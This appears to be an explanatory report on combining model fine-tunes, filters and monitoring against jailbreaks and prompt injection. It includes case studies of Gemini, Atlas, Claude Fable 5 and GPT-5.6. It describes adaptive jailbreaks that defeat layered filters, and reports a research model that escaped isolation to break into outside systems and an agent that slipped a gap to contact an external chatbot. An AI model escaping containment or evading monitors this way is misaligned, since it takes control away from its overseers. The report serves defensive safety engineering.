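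Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they miss a report or fail to follow their own framework. The maximum is about the same as the fixed costs of the filter plus fine-tune in the example. A promise to respond quickly therefore carries more legal weight in the framework than in a blog post, but a developer that fears the fine may prefer a vague framework.

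## Combining a small fine-tune with better filters

In the worked example, the filter left 10 percent of the harm, the fine-tune left 20 percent, and the two together left only 2 percent. The case for paying for both depends heavily on that last figure. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every safeguard misses some attacks.
2. A filter and a fine-tuned model miss different ones.
3. An attack has to get past both to do harm.
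4. So the combination lets through less than either safeguard alone.

Every safeguard misses something, and engineers in other dangerous industries plan for this. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly describes stacking safeguards for redundancy.

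An attack has to pass both safeguards only where both are running.

The claim that the fine-tune and the filter miss different attacks is harder to assess. They do work differently. A sob story that persuades the model to help doesn't make its answer harder for an output filter to recognise, and a retrained model may refuse coded requests that the filter can't read. The Frontier Model Forum lists behavioural alignment and detection as separate kinds of mitigation, but safeguards of different kinds can fail together. If the shop built both from English examples, a question in Portuguese might get the dangerous advice out of the model and past the filter.

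### How overlapping failures change the result

The share of attacks that get through is

P(both fail) = P(filter misses) × P(model complies, given that the filter missed)

where P stands for probability. Suppose the filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the fine-tuned model complies with 20 percent. If the failures are independent, the model also complies with 20 percent of the attacks that the filter misses, and 0.10 × 0.20 gives 2 percent. If the model instead complies with 60 percent of what the filter misses, the result is 6 percent. Three times as many attacks get through, although each safeguard tested alone has the same failure rate as before.

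At worst, the model complies with every attack the filter misses. Then 10 percent of attacks get through, and the fine-tune adds nothing while the filter is running. Even a modest overlap between the two kinds of failure lets many more attacks through, since the 6 percent case corresponds to a correlation of only one third.

Failures can coincide simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose nine attacks in ten are crude, and the filter misses 5 percent of these while the model complies with 15 percent. The rest are skilled, and the filter misses 55 percent of them while the model complies with 65 percent. Overall, the filter still fails on 10 percent of attacks and the model on 20 percent. Even if the two safeguards fail independently within each group, 4.25 percent of all attacks get past both, and about five in six of those are skilled.

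The overlap also raises the daily cost of harm, H, above which the combination is worth its price. In the 180-day example, the filter and the fine-tune run together for the last 150 days. If they let 6 percent of the harm through, the combination leaves the equivalent of 5 + 25 × 0.10 + 150 × 0.06 = 16.5 days of full harm, instead of 10.5. Its total cost is $1,010,000 + 16.5H, compared with $410,000 + 22.5H for the filter alone. The two costs are equal when H is $600,000 / 6, so the threshold rises from $50,000 to $100,000 a day. If the model complies with a share c of the filter's misses, the threshold is $40,000 / (1 − c) a day, which reaches $400,000 when c is 90 percent.

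The overlap matters much less when the fine-tune is cheap. If ten findings share the training cost, the overlap raises the harm at which the combination becomes the best choice only from about $8,300 to $10,000 a day. For the shop, even a cheap fine-tune might not be worthwhile. Its prompt line and filter would leave about $20 of harm a day, so a perfect fine-tune could save at most $3,600 over 180 days. That estimate assumes the filter catches nine tenths of what the prompt line fails to prevent.

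Developers can measure c by collecting attacks that get past the filter and trying them on the fine-tuned model. They can't calculate it from the two overall failure rates measured separately.

### Protection while training is under way

A filter also helps before the fine-tune is ready. In the example, it is live for the last 25 days of the wait and cuts the harm over that period to the equivalent of 2.5 days of full harm. Adding the filter to the fine-tune saves 49.5 such days in total, 22.5 of them during the wait. Those 22.5 days don't depend on how much the filter and the fine-tune overlap, because the filter is still protecting the old model.

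A filter can quickly block a known technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, it had a new filter that blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the model in over 99 percent of cases. Training against that jailbreak could improve results only in the remaining cases, which are less than 1 percent. The training would mainly help against related techniques that the filter doesn't recognise.

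The need for protection during training is a reason to install a filter first, but not to keep it once the fine-tune is live. In the example, the filter still costs $2,000 a day in false positives after that point. If the failures are independent, it cuts the remaining harm from 20 percent of H to 2 percent, which is worth the cost when H is above about $11,000 a day. With the larger overlap, it cuts the harm only to 6 percent, so H must be above about $14,000 a day to justify the cost.

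### Gemini with a warning and a fine-tune

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few direct comparisons of safeguards used separately and together. The researchers tested whether prompt injections could make Gemini give away private data. In one test, the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation that an attacker has tampered with. The attack succeeds only if Gemini copies the user's passport number into the calendar event.

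The researchers first tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0 without retraining it. Four changed the material the model read, and four tried to detect attacks. The detectors gave only middling protection. One, set to flag 1 percent of harmless material, still let the best attack succeed more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers got much better results by following the outside material in the prompt with a warning not to expose private information.

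These defences often looked better than they were when the attacker could not adapt. The researchers ran three automated attackers against each of the eight defences. In 16 of the 24 pairings, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence.

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe answers, and added reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the strongest attacker succeeded in the calendar test.

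| Model | No added defence | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, without the fine-tune | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with the fine-tune | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Combining the warning with the fine-tune worked better than either alone, but the warning provided most of the protection. Adding the warning to the fine-tuned model prevented more than 90% of the successful attacks. With the warning in place, switching from the older model to the fine-tuned one reduced successful attacks by about 40%, from 54 to 31 on a test set of 500 examples.

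The result is also better than the rate of about 10.2 percent (0.108 × 0.946) expected if the fine-tune had the same effect with and without the warning. This may be because the training taught Gemini 2.5 to follow the warning more reliably, since the researchers produced the safe training answers by showing the model the warning. But Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in many other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the fine-tune.

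The fine-tune looks more useful in the other tests. The researchers had included the email tool in the training data but left out the calendar tool. On email, the strongest attacker's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 percent. Across both tools and all three attackers, success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and the model didn't noticeably lose general ability. Testing only with old attacks would have made the fine-tune look much more effective. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 to 18 percent.

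This is decent evidence for combining retraining with another safeguard, though not specifically with a filter, because the warning is an instruction. The warning would also hinder users who want Gemini to share their details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues expect both the warning and the detectors to do worse against multi-step attacks. They consider adversarial training necessary but would never rely on it alone, partly because they tested it against the same kinds of attack used in the training.

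### Atlas and its automated attacker

The automated attacker behind OpenAI's December 2025 update to its Atlas browser could try each idea in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. It led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

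OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against these attacks, prioritizing those that the current version failed to resist. It also examined records of successful attacks for weaknesses in its monitoring, the safety instructions the model reads, and the rest of the system. It can also imitate real adversaries' attacks and put them through the same process. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so the case doesn't show how much either change contributed, or whether the two together worked better than one alone would have.

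Using one automated attacker to improve both the fine-tune and the filters saves time, since the record of a single attack can supply a training example and expose a gap in monitoring. But both then improve mainly against attacks the automated attacker can find, so people who attack the product in unfamiliar ways are still useful, even if they find far fewer attacks.

Atlas also requires users to confirm certain actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Unlike the model and the filter, this safeguard fails mostly because users approve actions without reading them. An attentive user could stop an injection that got past both the model and a filter, provided the agent still requested confirmation.

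### Refusals by the model and blocks by the interface

From outside, it can be hard to tell which safeguard stopped a request. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched the index on 1 December, models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, but refusing harmful requests counts for more. One of the five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves subjects such as flattery and bias for later versions.

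The separation matters because one service can rely on its filters much more than another with the same score. In this invented example, each service stops 95 of 100 harmful requests.

| | Blocked by the interface | Refused by the model | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Service B | 60 | 35 | 5 |

If both filters failed, service A would still refuse at least 90 requests, but service B might refuse as few as 35. Such failures happen. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on its contractors' platforms for almost a year. A customer who saw only the total would have no reason to prefer service A.

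However, service B's model isn't necessarily weak, since it might also have refused many of the 60 requests the interface blocked. Usually only the developer can check this, by testing the model with the filter off. The figures do give c, the conditional rate in the formula. Service B's interface let 40 requests through and the model answered 5 of them, so c is 12.5 percent. For service A it is about 5 percent.

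Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same, but tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces. The index's ranking therefore compares some models that have several safeguards with others that have only one. This is fair for a reader who wants to know what an attacker could get, but a company choosing a model to run behind its own filter would learn more from the models' refusals alone.

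### OpenAI's layers in practice

OpenAI uses more than a fine-tune and a filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes as more people get access to a model, as 日本時事新聞 summarises:

| Stage | Main protections |
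|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Training for intended behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Training for intended behaviour, filters and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on the other safeguards. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

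OpenAI tightened these arrangements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. On 20 September, a research agent got through another gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent places.

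In September, monitoring caught what isolation had missed, but only after some questions had gone out. OpenAI's account describes its practice and can't establish how well the layers work overall, because a failure that every layer missed wouldn't appear in it and OpenAI didn't run a comparison with fewer layers. The incident also tested isolation and monitoring rather than a filter and a fine-tune.

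### Objections to combining the two

A fine-tune and a filter built from the same data may have the same weaknesses. For example, when Google DeepMind prepared the training answers for its fine-tune, it used one of its detectors to discard any in which the model seemed to follow the planted instructions. Any bad answer the detector missed stayed in the training set as an example to copy. If a developer then installed the same detector as a filter, the model and the filter could fail on the same attacks.

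Using different data for each safeguard reduces this problem, and so does giving them different inputs, as Anthropic does with its probe and separate filter. A developer can go further by training the model on attacks that get past the filter. If this cut c from 60 to 10 percent, 1 percent of attacks would get through, half as many as if the safeguards failed independently. To measure c accurately, the developer would have to keep some of those attacks out of the training set and repeat the measurement whenever the filter changed.

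False positives are a more predictable drawback. The safeguards' false positive rates nearly add, whereas their miss rates multiply. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and the fine-tuned model independently refuses 1 percent, together they turn away 1.99 percent. Overlap helps here, because two safeguards that make the same mistakes turn away only 1 percent in total.

The worked example assumed that fine-tuning causes no unnecessary refusals. If it caused half as many as the filter, at a cost of $1,000 a day, the threshold for using both would rise from $50,000 to $62,500 a day, or from $100,000 to $125,000 with the larger overlap. A developer can respond to the extra refusals by loosening the filter. If the filter misses half of all attacks and the model complies with a fifth of the attacks that reach it, 10 percent get through, the same as with the strict filter alone,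 provided the two fail independently.

False positives push developers to loosen filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent for this reason, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons. But a developer who loosens a filter because the model now refuses more loses some of the protection the second safeguard was meant to add, and should first measure the fine-tuned model and filter together again.

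Having several safeguards can also make it easier to excuse a weak one. A team that knows there is a filter may settle for a poor fine-tune, and the people who build the filter may count on the model to refuse. A combined figure can hide a weak safeguard. In the Gemini result, the combined attack success rate was 6.2 percent, but without the warning, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. Developers can guard against this by setting a minimum standard for each safeguard and testing each one with the others switched off. That minimum matters more than the combined score where a serious fault would leave the model as the only protection, as with published weights.

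Attackers who adapt have defeated layered systems, including one version of Anthropic's filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models tested, though none against the two strongest. Against adaptive attackers, combining the fine-tune with the filter mainly gives the developer more time and more warnings. If every attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker facing only the filter from the example would trigger it 9 times, on average, before the first success. Adding the fine-tune raises that to 45 times if the two defenses fail independently and 15 if their failures overlap. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so they would probably need fewer, and the extra warnings help only if the developer acts on them before an attempt succeeds.

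## Two disputed cases from 2026: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 to the public, although British government testers had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their tests. The companies and the government agree on these dates:

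| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, goes to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI gives GPT‑5.6 to a few partners, at the government's request |
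| 30 June | The department lifts its restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT‑5.6 generally available |

### Amazon's finding

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market. Anthropic confirms that they got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

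Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reported flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considers the requests defensive, and says the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing fixes. The test scripts she describes and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may be the same thing, because the usual way to check that a flaw is fixed is to try to trigger it.

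### From a phone call to an export order

Amazon told Anthropic promptly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Both accounts can be true, but if the call prompted the evaluation, officials had about a day to complete it.

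The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In a Politico quote repeated by IAPP, a senior official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited an unspecified national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Both models were still running when the order came at 5:21 p.m.

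The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had shut everyone out by about 10 p.m. If the cleaning shop's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that night, however well it had done in the shop's tests. A company that rents its model should keep a second one ready.

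Ninety minutes is too little time to train a filter. Anthropic could perhaps have lowered its blocking threshold, or sent all doubtful coding requests to a weaker model while it investigated. The published accounts don't mention either side proposing this.

### Two ways of judging the same jailbreak

Anthropic judged the finding by what the jailbreak had produced. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The severity scale Anthropic later drafted gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks with no capability gain. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every leading developer from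 releasing new ones.

Officials judged the jailbreak by how capable the underlying model was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that models below Mythos's level didn't count as national security threats. On this view, GPT‑5.5 could give the same answers as Fable 5 without being as dangerous.

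According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer can demonstrate that a safeguard meets this standard, because even after many failed attacks, the next one might succeed.

But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also incomplete. It shows only that Amazon obtained nothing special from code whose flaws were already known. The officials worried about what an attacker might get from other code, where a Mythos-class model could find flaws that weaker models miss. A direct test would use the same technique, with the filters on, on problems that only such a model can solve. Neither Anthropic's account nor the officials' public statements describe such a test.

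Most outside opinion favoured Anthropic. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 100 security researchers also objected to the ban (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Their objection is good evidence that the ban hampered defenders but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

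The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If these reports are right, repairing Fable 5's filters could not have met all of the government's concerns.

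### A filter for the reported technique

Anthropic fixed the problem with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Under that arrangement, the filter may not achieve much against this finding. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so an attacker who repeated the experiment might get much the same result from the replacement. The filter does block any extra help Fable 5 could have given on harder code, which is what the officials feared. The filter therefore makes more sense on the officials' view of the danger than on Anthropic's.

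Anthropic admits that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even before Fable 5 was withdrawn, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent.

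Anthropic's account describes no retraining of Fable 5 itself. A filter was a suitable fix because the problem was a gap in filter coverage. Amazon's technique let through a request that only the filters' wide safety margin was meant to stop. Fine-tuning the model to refuse such work would probably have made it worse at repairing software, which is a large part of its value to programmers. Moussouris predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and the extra blocked coding requests partly support her prediction.

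The filter fits the severity of the finding less well, whichever side was right. If the finding involved only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintained, blocking that work brought little benefit and inconvenienced many programmers. If any bypass of such a capable model was serious, a filter aimed at one technique was too narrow. But as a way to end the withdrawal, the filter did Anthropic little harm, because frustrating some users was much better than losing the product's whole value every day it was offline.

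### The terms of Fable 5's return

The government first relaxed its controls on Mythos 5, the less protected model, clearing it on 26 June for a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Officials evidently cared more about knowing who the users were than about how many filters the model had.

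Four days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These terms concern Anthropic's future conduct and are little evidence of whether Amazon's finding had been serious.

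Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as relying on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. The new filter may well have affected that evaluation. The department had found the old safeguards inadequate on 12 June, but Anthropic reports that the department's own testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

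Neither side has publicly accepted the other's rating, but they agreed on terms for restoring the model, and Anthropic began work with other companies on a common scale for the next dispute. Both sides also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the jailbreak. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the government could have hindered the sale.

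### What British testers found in GPT‑5.6

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT‑5.6 models. In UK AISI's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT‑5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold inside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol one level below the company's highest risk category because it couldn't carry out whole attacks on well-defended targets by itself.

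UK AISI attacked GPT‑5.6's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. The public evidence for this comes from OpenAI, since AISI's blog has no post on these safeguards. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate how easily testers broke its product, so its account is probably reliable on that point.

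The result was also unsurprising given UK AISI's earlier test of GPT‑5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI had three groups of testers looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT‑5.6, and its evidence that the repairs worked differs between them.

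| Testers | What they found | State of the repair at launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attackers, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours | A jailbreak that solved 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on | The same attack solved 0% |
| Four private organisations, from 3 June | OpenAI gives no count | OpenAI says it mitigated every finding |
| UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific ones. The institute expected more testing to find similar ones |

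The drop from 10 percent to zero is the only before-and-after figure, and it covers one attack. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under that jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6 percent it solved without any jailbreak. The model's own refusals therefore seem to have prevented little on this benchmark, and nearly all the protection came from the filters around it. The model would probably complete most requests that the filters missed.

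OpenAI doesn't specify what it changed to stop this attack. It trained all three models to refuse prohibited hacking requests and resist jailbreaks, but doesn't describe any further training in response to UK AISI's findings. In tests without the filters, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT‑5.5. The main additions were outside the model's training. New classifiers, which work much like Anthropic's probe, can pause an answer while a second check decides whether to block it. On a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples, the whole monitoring system caught 80.6 percent, compared with 94.8 percent in biology.

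OpenAI also accepted more false positives. Its July card says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, and that they also block some ordinary users, who can retry the prompt on a weaker model. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, doesn't mention the tenfold increase. OpenAI may have tightened the filters during the preview, or it may only have decided to explain them. OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it released new versions of Sol and Luna in August.

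### The case for releasing GPT‑5.6 anyway

OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who has to find a new jailbreak for each one will make slow progress. This is a good reason not to worry much about narrow jailbreaks, but it doesn't address UK AISI's jailbreaks, some of which worked throughout long tasks. OpenAI considers jailbreaks of that kind the most important to block.

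Its better argument is that UK AISI had information that outside attackers lack. UK AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. Outsiders have none of this information and also risk losing their accounts. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak of GPT‑5.6 Sol or Fable 5 for its leaderboard, which supports the view that ordinary attackers have a much harder time. But nobody has measured how much longer UK AISI's jailbreaks would have taken without the inside information, and an attacker who obtained a stolen jailbreak wouldn't need to develop one.

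OpenAI also expects broad access to help defenders, because its tests suggest that GPT‑5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Anthropic and Moussouris made much the same argument for Fable 5.

### Why the responses differed

| | Amazon's finding in Fable 5 | UK AISI's findings in GPT‑5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal for hacking |
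| Help obtained | Known and planted flaws, with one exploit demonstration | Long tasks, including exploit development |
| Could weaker models do the same? | Yes, in Anthropic's tests | Not reported |
| Company's response | A new filter aimed at the technique | Mitigations aimed at the specific jailbreaks |
| US government's action | Export controls three days after public release | A request for a limited preview before public release |

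On the published evidence, UK AISI's findings were broader and gave an attacker more help, yet only Amazon's led to a recall. Officials say this is because Mythos was far more capable than other models. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's spring tests. The Decoder reports that GPT‑5.5 matched an earlier version of Mythos at simulated attacks in those tests, and GPT‑5.6 Sol then did better than GPT‑5.5. Officials may have had secret evidence that Mythos 5 was far ahead.

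The companies also set different limits on what users can do. OpenAI lets ordinary users debug code and look for vulnerabilities in it, provided a person directs the work. The output Amazon got from Fable 5 might not have counted as a jailbreak if it had come from GPT‑5.6. Anthropic blocked more, so testers had more restrictions to bypass. A government that treats every bypass as serious therefore penalises a developer for setting a wide safety margin.

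Timing probably mattered too. OpenAI showed the government its plans and accepted a limited preview two weeks after officials had shown they could restrict a model already on sale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained only that the process wasn't "optimal". Anthropic had also told the government about its launch in advance, several times according to a source close to the company, and heard no objection. But the finding came after release, when any restriction meant taking the model away from customers.

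A political motive is harder to confirm or rule out. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, and the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell whether he was right. Kessler confirmed that the order was issued without the review by other departments that a licence application would receive, so the procedure offers little reassurance.

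Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to the safeguards of its most capable models as well as the models. The next dispute over how severe a finding is could therefore happen before launch, when delaying a model is much less disruptive than recalling it later.

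## Checking that the fix holds

OpenAI's only before-and-after figure for GPT‑5.6 covered a single attack. A fix can stop the recorded attack completely and still leave most of the fault in place. It can also break something that used to work. A developer therefore needs several checks, roughly in this order:

| Check | In the shop's case | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original attack | Ask the recorded questions again, many times each, on the live website | The bad advice returns |
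| Try held-out variants | Ask about stains, surfaces and languages that nobody used in building the fix | The advice returns in new wordings |
| Let informed testers attack again | Show testers the new prompt line and the filter's rule | They find a way around both |
| Test harmless look-alikes | Ask whether the two products are safe together | The filter blocks the warning |
| Rerun general tests | Try orders, deliveries and refunds | Answers get worse |
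| Release in stages | Give the change to a few customers first | Complaints or blocked answers rise |
| Watch production | Read a sample of real answers every week | Failures that no test predicted |

The early checks are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary. If the recorded questions still produce the bad advice, perhaps because nobody switched the filter on, the fix has already failed and the shop doesn't need to pay testers to attack it.

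### Known prompts and held-out variants

Success on the original prompts is weak evidence that the fix holds, because the developer knew those prompts when building it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, since developers patch widely circulated ones. The underlying method often works again in a new form, so their team at FAR.AI adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them.

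Held-out variants are examples of the same fault that were not used in training or in writing the filter's rules. If a model was trained on an example, a good answer to it may show only that the model learned that example.

Suppose a jailbreak works 40 percent of the time, both on the known prompts and on held-out variants. After a fine-tune, it works 1 percent of the time on the known prompts but 25 percent on the held-out ones. The model has learned to recognise the prompts it saw, but most of the fault remains. An attacker who tried ten new variants would have about a 94 percent chance that at least one worked. But if nine tenths of the test prompts were known ones, the pooled success rate would be only 3.4 percent, which would make the fix look much better than it is.

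The developer should next check which variants still succeed. If half the variants succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half 48 percent, the fix covers some wordings well and does nothing for the rest. Adding the failures to the training data may help, but those variants are then no longer held out, so the developer needs new ones.

Comparing many candidate fixes on one held-out set also tends to make the winner look better than it is. If 20 filters each have a true miss rate of 25 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, the one that scores best on 100 variants will typically miss only about 17. It's worth keeping a final set that nobody opens until the team has chosen its fix.

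How the developer splits examples between training and testing also matters. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests for training and a different 100 for testing, all in the same jailbreak format. A split like this can show that a fix extends to new requests, but the developer has to hold out whole attack methods from training to learn whether it extends to new ones.

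*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after safety training on some categories of one kind of jailbreak, most of the held-out categories became easier to exploit, apparently because the model had learned surface patterns. A developer who hadn't measured the held-out categories before training would have missed this change.

### Testers who know about the fix

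A held-out set is still a fixed list, but real attackers learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of 12 defences withstood attackers who adapted to them. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, even though a fixed attack always failed.

A good score against fixed attacks doesn't predict whether a model will resist adaptive ones. *aiXamine* (2026) rates models on a 100-point scale, where higher is safer. Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 on a set of direct jailbreaks and 96 against an adaptive attacker, while Gemini 3 scored 94.9 and 20, respectively.

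Longer conversations can expose a similar gap. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. For 8 of 15 models, the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Against GPT‑5.4, 2.7 percent of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7 percent of longer ones, though Amazon's Nova models did worse against single messages. Turning on reasoning in one version of Grok cut the success rate of longer attacks by 45 percentage points, so a retest has to use the settings that customers will get.

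The developer should tell testers what changed and, if possible, let them see the filter's scores, as Anthropic did with the government testers. It should also agree with them in advance on how long the testing will last. Otherwise a team eager to release can stop the test as soon as the results look good.

The shop's best testers would be people who write the way its customers do, with spelling mistakes and in several languages.

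### Harmless requests and staged release

A fix that blocks everything passes every attack test, so a report of attack test results should also include results on harmless requests that resemble the attacks. General tests need to cover the product's own tasks as well as the usual benchmarks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of changes between Claude versions, found that one model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another wrapped its answers in extra data. Either fault could break the software that reads the answers, but an average correctness score can hide it.

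A staged release, in which a small share of users gets the change first, catches excessive blocking well but is a poor way to measure security. The service in the earlier example gets 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day. If 1 percent of its traffic gets a new filter, and the false positive rate has doubled from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, the filter will block about 100 harmless requests on the first day instead of 50, which the developer will notice at once. But the same traffic contains only about ten harmful requests, too few to show whether the filter catches more of them.

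Staging also leaves everyone else on the old version, so after a dangerous finding they still need a crude fix in the meantime. The shop is too small to learn much from staging. If 5 percent of its customers got the change, those customers would ask 100 questions a month, and even the original fault would have appeared in only one or two of them.

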